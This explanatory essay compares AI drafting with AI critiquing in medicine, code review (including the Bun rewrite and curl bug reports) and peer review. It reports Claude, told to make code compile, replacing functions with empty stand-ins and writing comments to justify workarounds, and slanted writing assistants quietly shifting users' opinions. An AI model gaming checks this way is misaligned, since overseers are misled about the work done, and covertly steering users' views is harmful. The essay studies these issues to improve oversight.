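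The radiologists who gave an opinion first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 judgments, and those changes amounted to about 5% of the cases where they and the AI had disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Only about half of the AI's flags were right, so many of the disagreements were its mistakes, but 5% is still very low. These radiologists seem to have anchored on their own opinions.

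Doctors in the Everett trial revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. The doctors had a written comparison of the two opinions for each case and had to decide explicitly whether to keep their answers. The radiologists had to reopen a 33-item form they had just completed.

Other studies find that an AI's opinion influences people more when it comes early. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries influenced shoppers more when they appeared before other customers' reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate about as much weight as their own first estimate, and that time pressure strengthened the effect. This is worrying for busy clinics, which are the most likely to want the AI to go first.

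The best evidence for having the doctor diagnose first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis and least accurate without advice. Those who got the advice afterwards examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Thinking aloud may have made the physicians engage with the advice more than they would in a normal clinic.

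This result conflicts with the Everett trial, where showing the AI's answer first worked better. One possible explanation is echoing, since an AI that repeats the doctor's list has less to add when it goes second. Another is that the AI in the Everett trial scored 12 points higher than the unaided doctors, so anchoring on its answers usually helped. Seeing a strong AI's answer first may reduce errors overall but make people worse at catching the AI's own errors, which matter particularly to a hospital that wants meaningful oversight.

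Even doctors who answer correctly on their own can accept wrong advice from a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with it. When a physician's unaided answer was right and the model's advice was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 65% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of the time when the advice had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one.

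### Separate judgments, then a comparison

Whichever of them judges first, the AI and the doctor can each assess a case without anchoring on the other's opinion. The AI can work from the patient's record alone, and the software can hide the AI's result until the doctor has committed to an answer. GEMINI's breast screening readers worked in roughly this way, finishing their own reading before they saw the AI's opinion.

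Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever a model combines its own reasoning with a person's. It would therefore be safer for the software to show the AI's stored answer unchanged beside the doctor's, along with any summary of their differences. Asking for the doctor's answer first also takes time. In the Everett trial, after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, cases took an average of 723 seconds when the doctor went first and 631 when the AI did. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order, but their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference.

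Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that when a person and an AI disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In every dataset, this method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

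The gain came from how people handle disagreement. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people with advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time. Independent judgments were more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. On the cases the AI got wrong, independent judgments were about 12 points less accurate than those of a person with advice.

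The arrangement needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In those cases two people were being compared with one, so some of the benefit may come from the extra human opinion. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for breaking ties. That makes sense where senior doctors are scarce, and in their data a strong second judge helped weak first judges most.

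A live version might do worse than the simulation, in which the second person judged each case without seeing either earlier opinion. The arbitrators in AIMS could see the AI's marks, and they overruled most of its correct recalls for cancers that the original screening had missed. To get the simulated benefit, a hospital would have to hide both opinions from the second doctor, who might reasonably object.

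A critic that makes its own diagnosis can do so before it sees the doctor's, but one that looks for gaps in the doctor's reasoning has to read that reasoning first. Even an AI that sees only the patient's record may not be fully independent of the doctor, because the doctor usually wrote the record. A doctor who suspects a chest infection asks about coughing and writes down the answers, but may never ask the question that would have pointed to a clot in the lung. The written cases in these trials gave the doctor and the AI the same facts, which someone else had chosen.

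## Code review by people and by AI

AI-written code should be easier to check than an AI-written letter or diagnosis, because programmers can run a program and often see at once whether it works, while doctors may wait years to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. The main difficulty is that AI can write far more code than people can read, so programmers increasingly leave part of the checking to automated tests and other AIs.

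A programmer usually proposes a change to shared software as a pull request, which shows the lines to add or delete. In code review, another programmer reads those lines, comments on them, and approves the change or asks for revisions. Somebody then merges the approved change into the program. Automated tests also run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones.

Tests catch only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for. Suppose a program should open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it checks whether each file's location begins with those characters. It opens "/safedir/report" and refuses "/private/report", so tests of those two cases pass. But it also opens "/safedir-old/report", which is in a different folder, and those tests don't catch the error.

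*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example of ChatGPT making this kind of mistake. The task came from a 2022 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, who found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That assistant was much weaker than current ones, so the experiment provides little evidence of how secure AI-written code is now.

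A human reviewer might notice the mistake, but many reviews are not thorough. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviews typically involved a brief discussion, few reviewers and a quick approval. Careful reviews take a long time. McAleese and colleagues paid experienced programmers to review ChatGPT's code, and the programmers spent about 50 minutes on each answer, although most of the programs were short.

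When AI is the author, people have to read more as it writes more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that each of its engineers was producing three times as much code as a year earlier. If reviewers had spent the same total time, each line would have received a third of the attention. Anthropic called review a bottleneck and wrote that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads".

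### How people review AI-written code

Duma and colleagues counted the reviews of pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most had no recorded review. The picture changes when the comparison covers only projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and people:

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
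|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people reviewed AI-written and human-written changes about equally often. The 61% therefore partly reflects the kind of project that accepts AI agents, and some of those projects may review few changes of any kind. The person who asked the agent for a change may also have read the code without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read it.

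People did write different comments on AI-written and human-written changes. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written changes. Even the remaining comments are weak evidence that somebody evaluated the code, because they included "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

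Projects seem to choose which AI-written changes to review according to risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. Among AI-written changes, these projects skipped review for 69% of changes to tests, 41% of reorganisations of existing code, and 25% of bug fixes. They skipped review for 8% to 14% of human-written changes of each type. The share of AI-written changes that nobody reviewed fell steadily over the period studied.

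The median time to merge a change into the program was also shorter for AI-written changes than for human-written ones in every month. But when people do review AI-written code, it may take more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review. Both findings can be true because an AI agent can answer a comment within minutes, while a human author may take a day.

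It is harder to tell how many defects get through. Rahman and Shihab's *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that programmers later changed AI-written code less often than human-written code, but that the changes to AI-written code were more often corrections. This could happen even if both kinds of code needed correcting equally often. For example, if programmers changed 20% of AI-written code and 60% of those changes were corrections, they would have corrected 12% of it. They would also have corrected 12% of human-written code if they changed 30% of it and 40% of those changes were corrections.

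### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, one engineer supervised an AI translation that was much too large for a person to review line by line. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and added about a million lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so the company had an interest in the project's success.

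At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful reviewer can read 500 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner instead set up a process in which up to 64 copies of Claude wrote code and checked one another's work:

1. One copy translated a file, following a guide that Sumner had worked out with Claude beforehand.
2. Two other copies looked for errors. They saw the change but not the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume the code was wrong.
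3. Another copy made the corrections.

This was the third design on a huge scale, with one AI drafting, others criticising, and a person making the final decision. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but mostly checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and following the guide. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, after being told to make the program compile (turn into something a computer can run), Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

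Three things replaced much of the code reading that would otherwise have been needed. The old program served as a specification, because the new one was supposed to behave the same way. Bun also had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux and worked with either version. Before merging the code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. Finally, the Rust compiler rejects several common memory errors, except in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the code.

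Even so, 19 known errors got through, all of which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line ran a necessary step inside a check of its result. Zig always ran the step, but Rust leaves such checks, and any step inside them, out of the version that users receive. The code still worked in the developers' own version. Someone comparing the two lines side by side could easily have approved the translation.

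Nineteen errors is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only those that people had found by July, about eight weeks after the merge. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Anthropic has used the new version in its programming tool, Claude Code, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked an installed copy of Claude Code and found signs that it contained the new Bun.

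Sumner's oversight was meaningful in that Sumner understood the program, could have stopped the project, and changed the process when it produced bad code. But this way of working depends on a reliable specification. Two Rust versions of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, appeared in autumn 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, argued in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI could produce them because the original's code, documentation and thousands of tests amounted to "a perfect specification".

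New software has no original to compare it with. If an AI writes both the program and its tests, the tests may only check the program against the AI's interpretation of the task, which could differ from what users need. The tests are then among the most important things for a person to read. The projects that left 69% of AI-written test changes unreviewed may have skipped some of their most important reviews.

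### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can also check code that people write, which is the critic design. Early tools usually had access to only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, but current ones can examine the whole program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the rest of the code and run it.

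In Anthropic's reviewer, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. The system then tries to verify the bugs, ranks them by severity, and posts comments beside the relevant lines. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, the findings neither approve nor block a change, so people still make that decision.

Before Anthropic used this system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. The system raised at least one issue in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of changes shorter than 50. One of the short changes, a single line, would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer responsible said they would not have caught the problem.

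Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true false-alarm rate could be higher, since engineers may ignore comments they think are wrong instead of marking them. Anthropic also sells the reviewer, and didn't report in its announcement how many bugs the reviewer missed.

OpenAI published a more useful measure of how people respond. When its reviewer comments on a change, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. In the prescription example, doctors acted on 60% of correct flags. OpenAI's figure covers all comments, and some of those its programmers ignored were presumably wrong or trivial, so they may have acted on well over 60% of the correct and important ones.

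Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They proposed that a comment is worth making when this sum is positive:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the time a correct comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check, and *F* is the extra time a false alarm wastes. Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves ten hours, a 5% chance is enough. A reviewer with one fixed threshold will therefore either bother people with trivial problems or fail to mention some serious ones.

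A critic that flags fewer bugs can still leave fewer errors in total if it is less noisy. By the critic formula, a critic that flags 80% of bugs but is so noisy that programmers act on only 40% of its correct flags removes 32% of the bugs. A critic that flags 50% of bugs and gets programmers to act on 80% of its correct flags removes 40%.

Independent findings are more mixed than the companies' reports. Duma and colleagues cite several studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual work in some cases but produced more comments without making reviews faster. They also cite a study of more than 22,000 AI comments on GitHub, in which programmers were more likely to change their code when a comment included a specific replacement.

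Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. They report, without giving figures, that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, which suggests that any such overreliance hasn't cancelled out the benefit at OpenAI.

### Bad and good bug reports at curl

The curl project shows how much human work an AI critic can create, first with false reports and then with correct ones. Stenberg estimates that curl has 30 billion installations, in devices from phones to cars, so a security flaw in it could affect many people. From 2019, the project paid outsiders who reported such flaws.

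| Period | Security reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | About 15–16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

During 2025, people used AI to produce long, convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Three or four members of curl's security team worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours on reports for every real flaw it confirmed. The Linux news site LWN reported that Stenberg tried requiring people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders, and shaming them publicly. None of this worked well enough, and Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that bug-bounty payments would stop at the end of January 2026.

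The reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that almost all of them now involved AI and that most were very good. The end of the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models were also getting better. Many other open-source projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that ending the payments was not the whole explanation.

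The project had also been running AI tools on its own code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that three of these tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more security flaws. AI reviewers from two other companies also comment on proposed changes. Stenberg wrote that curl's code would be worse without them, and that they add to human review without replacing it. Stenberg had no reason to promote these products and had spent much of the previous year complaining about AI, so Stenberg's account is stronger evidence than the companies' own claims.

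AI is much better at finding bugs in curl than at judging how serious they are. In May 2026, an analysis with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The curl team agreed with one, and rated it as low in severity. The November scan by another Anthropic service listed 45, of which the team judged:

- five to be security flaws
- 36 to be ordinary bugs
- three not to be bugs at all
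- one to be the reverse of the truth, since the proposed repair would have created the flaw that the report warned about.

Of these 45 reports, 91% described a real problem, but only 11% described a problem of the kind reported. The false-alarm rate is therefore 9% or 89%, depending on whether the team needs to know about any real problem or only the kind reported. Somebody still had to read all 45 to find the five that mattered and the one that was dangerous to follow.

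Good reports take longer to handle than obviously bad ones. The team must work out whether each bug is a security risk and usually has to write the fix itself, even when the AI suggests one. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as describing "a never-before seen or experienced pressure" on the team. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 security flaws that year, compared with about 12 per year before the surge. It had also begun handling the less serious flaws in public, partly so that more people could help.

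Human capacity therefore limits what AI can contribute as a critic as well as an author. At curl, the main constraint is no longer how many of the bugs the AI catches. When Stenberg wrote about the November scan, 11 of the bugs it found were still waiting for someone to fix them. But the existing code stays in place while people work through those bugs, whereas an AI that writes code faster than people can review it adds new code that nobody has checked.

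### Using one AI to criticise another

Companies that train language models were among the first to need help checking AI output. If the people who rate a model's answers miss an error, training on those ratings may teach the model to repeat it. OpenAI has therefore tested whether an AI critic helps raters catch more errors.

In the first of these experiments, described by William Saunders and colleagues in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters looked for flaws in summaries of short texts. Some raters also saw eight criticisms written by a model. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), those raters found 50% more flaws in AI-written summaries than the other raters. When people had written deliberately misleading summaries, the share of planted flaws that raters noticed rose from 27% to 45% with the criticisms.

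That is a large improvement, but raters with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Minor criticisms increased the most, although the raters also found a greater number of serious flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the AI criticisms they used. The rest may have needed no editing, or the raters may have accepted them too readily, as clinicians sometimes do with AI drafts.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and trained a model called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to find them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers did. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the AI's criticism to a person's 63% of the time.

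The human reviewers may not have been the best available. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the relevant programming tools. However, the critic reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When an AI critic listed more problems, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones.

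People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They also reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone. So the people working with CriticGPT mainly removed false criticisms and found few extra bugs.

The experiment's design may explain this. Reviewers started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they often kept or deleted, but they less often added their own. In effect, the AI wrote the review and the person checked it. The evidence on anchoring suggests that reviewers might have found bugs CriticGPT missed if they had written their own comments first, but that would have taken longer.

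McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the criticism rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without the critic, a second person did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some people may have accepted criticisms that were wrong.

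These experiments used short texts and programs, whereas a bug in a real program can depend on several files. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was not suitable for everyday use. By October 2025, its successor was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, many of them presumably written at least partly by AI.

### Does a critic miss what its author missed?

OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and the copies of Claude that worked on Bun were also all the same model. If the writer makes a mistake because of a gap in the model's knowledge, the reviewer is likely to have the same gap.

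Adding more reviewers built on the same model as the AI that wrote the code may not help much. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 changes. Sixty are slips, and each reviewer built on the same model catches 80% of the slips it sees. The other 40 come from gaps that every copy of the model shares, so these reviewers miss all of them. One such reviewer leaves 52 errors, two leave about 42, and adding more cannot bring the total below 40. A single reviewer built on a different model that catches 60% of both kinds of error also leaves 40.

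The best available data come from OpenAI and are hard to interpret. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's model, and after 53% of its comments on human-written ones. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code. With less computing time, its performance fell faster on the model's code than on human-written code.

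Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. The differences could be explained by blind spots that the two AIs share, but there are other possible explanations, such as the bugs in AI-written code being harder to find. The test of known bugs also can't reveal the most worrying errors, those that every OpenAI model overlooks, because it used only problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed.

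A model's critique may also omit a problem that the model can partly detect. In the 2022 experiments, models were better at predicting whether their own answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Without a specific objection, a critic could still warn that the work is probably wrong, but this would give a reviewer little to check.

Sumner kept the reviewers of Bun from seeing the writer's reasoning because a copy of Claude that has written some code tends to defend it. This should reduce anchoring, just as hiding a doctor's diagnosis from an AI does, and the reviewers did find serious bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible. But hiding the reasoning can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and missing knowledge may explain the errors caused by subtle differences between Zig and Rust. All the reviewers were Claude, so we can't tell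 from this project whether another model would have caught those errors.

AI tools from several companies have examined the curl project's code. After three of them had led to hundreds of fixes, the Mythos analysis found about 20 more bugs, and the November scan found 41 real problems. Some of these were probably in code that had changed since the earlier scans, and the later models may have been stronger. Still, a team that uses one company's model to write its code has good reason to try another company's model to review it before paying for a second copy of the first.

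## AI comments compared with AI drafts in writing

Two good writers can answer the same question differently, so a piece of writing often has no single correct version. The remaining error rate covers plain errors, such as a wrong figure or a misquoted source, but an essay without errors can still fail if it argues for something its author doesn't believe. Comparing the two designs in writing therefore also means asking whose view the finished text expresses.

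In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did slightly better at creating content than whichever of the two did better alone, though the gain was uncertain. But a text could get a high quality score in such an experiment without expressing what its writer thinks.

Some of the best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers submitted to a conference or journal. Conferences ask experts for their own judgment, so it matters whether AI changes that judgment or only the wording of their reviews.

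### AI comments on reviews that people wrote

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of an AI critic that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, ran during its 2025 reviewing. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the AI sent private comments on any statements that were vague or unprofessional, or that the submitted paper already addressed. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms. If the reviewer ignored the comments, the review stayed as it was.

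One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to include results for one version of Llama, and the reviewer then asked about a newer version instead. Corrections like this were rare, because the AI had to quote the passage the reviewer had overlooked. Most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for AI comments, and 18,946 received them. Reviewers revised 26.6% of those reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the AI because it leaves out 2,692 chosen reviews that the AI didn't comment on because they were already well written. But even if reviewers revised none of the chosen reviews that got no comments, they revised 22.4% of all those chosen, so the comments clearly prompted many revisions.

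The evidence that the revisions improved the reviews comes from a more selective sample. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, whereas reviewers across the whole trial adopted only 17.7%. The 89% therefore shows how much the comments can help a reviewer who follows most of them, but doesn't measure how much they helped the average review.

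The comments had little effect on which papers the conference accepted. It accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for comments and 30.8% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The comments didn't significantly change reviewers' average scores either. That is a good result if the aim is to help reviewers express their own views more clearly. The trial provides no evidence that the comments prevented wrong decisions, but the AI wasn't built to do that.

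For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. On average, the reviewers rated the relevance of the comments and their own willingness to use such a tool again only about half a point above neutral on a seven-point scale. The survey found no evidence that the comments made reviewers feel less ownership of their reviews or less accountable for them. One reviewer reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

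Many of those interviewed called the comments generic. They wanted help with the hard parts of reviewing, such as judging whether a paper's ideas were new, but the AI mostly helped with wording. It left such judgments to the reviewers partly because it could offer little help with them. One reviewer also disliked getting criticism after finishing the work. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because they had less to fix or were more confident in their first opinion. The sample was probably unusually engaged, since 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial.

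### When AI writes the whole review

Another large AI conference, AAAI-26, had an AI write a complete review of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews were clearly labeled as AI-generated, gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers.

This arrangement fits neither design neatly, because the AI wrote the whole review but no reviewer had to correct or sign it. The AI acted as a critic for the people who wrote the papers, and its review gave the conference committee an extra opinion to read beside the human reviews.

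In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and include unhelpful suggestions. The papers' authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score threatened their paper less.

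Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% said the AI had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI had changed their evaluation of the paper.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI was poor at judging how new or important a paper was. A separate test supports this. Researchers planted 783 faults in copies of published papers, and the AI's reviews identified 64% of them. The reviews caught 76% of the faults in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. An earlier step devoted to significance had found 53%, so the AI left out some of these faults when it compiled the final review, and a committee member who read only that review would not have known about them.

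The AI reviews at AAAI-26 were labelled, but some reviewers elsewhere submit AI-written reviews under their own names, which comes closer to the author design. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had one review written by a person and one that a detection tool classified as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average and paid less attention to the clarity and significance of the research. Reviewers who hand their work to an AI may be more lenient anyway, so the AI might not account for the whole difference. But the conference can't tell how much of the reviewer's own judgment is in such a review.

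### How much people edit an AI's draft

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how 297 people with a background in computer science edit research paper abstracts. Each participant received three abstracts, either the published ones or versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. About half of each group learned whether a person or an AI had written the text. Three reviewers, who didn't know the source, then compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted on whether to accept it. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if the reviewers accepted their work.

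| Abstract and label | Average edit, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, no label | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, labelled | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, no label | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, labelled | 211 | 77.3% |

When the abstracts weren't labeled by source, people edited the AI's abstracts less than the human-written ones. They also rated the AI's abstracts as more readable, and people generally made fewer changes to abstracts they found easy to read. Participants with doctorates were an exception. They changed the AI's text more than the human text, possibly because they noticed weaknesses that others took for good style.

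People edited AI-written abstracts slightly less on average when the abstracts were labeled as AI-written, but chance could explain the difference. Labeling made a statistically significant difference only for human-written abstracts, which people edited less when they knew that a person had written them. The experiment gives publishers little reason to expect that labeling AI drafts will lead to more thorough editing.

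The differences in acceptance could also be due to chance. People reached a similar result with less editing when they started from the AI's unlabelled draft, which favours the author design. But the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show how many errors a careful reader would have caught. The participants were also summarising other people's research, and had no opinion of their own for the AI to displace.

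### Drafts that change the writer's opinion

An AI draft can influence what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

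The effect has since appeared on other subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, and few people realise that the AI is influencing them.

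For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written with an AI assistant, replaying their writing sessions as they talked, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. The assistant typically made a suggestion after the writer had paused for two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. Although writers could ignore the suggestions, they spent their time judging and elaborating on the AI's ideas instead of coming up with their own.

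Topics the AI had suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for the text that writers had accepted directly. A writer can therefore reject the AI's words and still adopt its idea. The writers may have been about to raise some of these topics anyway, since the suggestions followed from what they had already typed. Still, a count of accepted words probably understates the AI's influence. The writers felt fully in control because they could edit everything, but people are unlikely to correct an influence they haven't noticed.

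The researchers gave these assistants a deliberate slant, so an ordinary one may have a weaker effect. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an ordinary model, GPT-4o mini. People who had the AI generate much of their text wrote essays that took no side 69% more often than people without AI. They also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the result.

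People who used the same AI mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. This is close to a direct comparison of AI comments with AI drafts, and it favours comments. However, participants chose how to use the AI. Those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them, and might have written a neutral essay even without it.

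If an early suggestion can displace a writer's own ideas, starting without AI might help. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), the best-known study on this subject, recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Its main finding was that people who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided. In a later session, some of the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and some of the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Those who had started unaided remembered more of what they wrote.

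Only 18 people took part in that later session, so it is weak evidence about which order is better. Critics also objected to how the researchers analysed and reported the brain recordings. Even if the recordings are sound, weaker connectivity could simply mean that people do less work when an AI does some of it. It doesn't show that their essays were worse or that the effect lasts.

### Polished text can hide flaws

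Clumsy writing has often been a sign to readers that the work behind it needs a closer look. AI can remove that sign without improving the work. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, showed how this can mislead AI reviewers. They gave a language model 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and told it to rewrite them. AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average, although nobody had done any more research.

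This is a problem for the third design, in which one AI drafts and another criticises the draft, because a critic that rewards AI's writing style will give an AI author good marks for the wrong reason. The AI reviewers' scores also correlated much more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15), so a second AI review adds less independent opinion than a second human review would.

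Baumann and colleagues didn't test whether the rewritten papers also misled human reviewers, and the evidence about people is less direct. In the experiment by Hazra and colleagues, people edited an abstract less and felt more confident about it when they found it easy to read. Most of the primary care doctors in the simulation described earlier sent fluent drafts that contained dangerous errors. Both results suggest that polish makes people less watchful, but neither experiment compared rough and polished versions of the same mistake.

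### When the writer accepts every suggestion

A writer who finishes an essay, asks an AI to correct the grammar and accepts all the changes at once is nominally using the AI as a critic, but the finished essay is the AI's version.

Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models often changed the meaning. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the edited version, this became "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. If the student had accepted every change without reading it, they would have submitted a claim they disagreed with. The models were smaller, cheaper versions of commercial systems, and stronger ones may be better at following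 instructions to correct only grammar.

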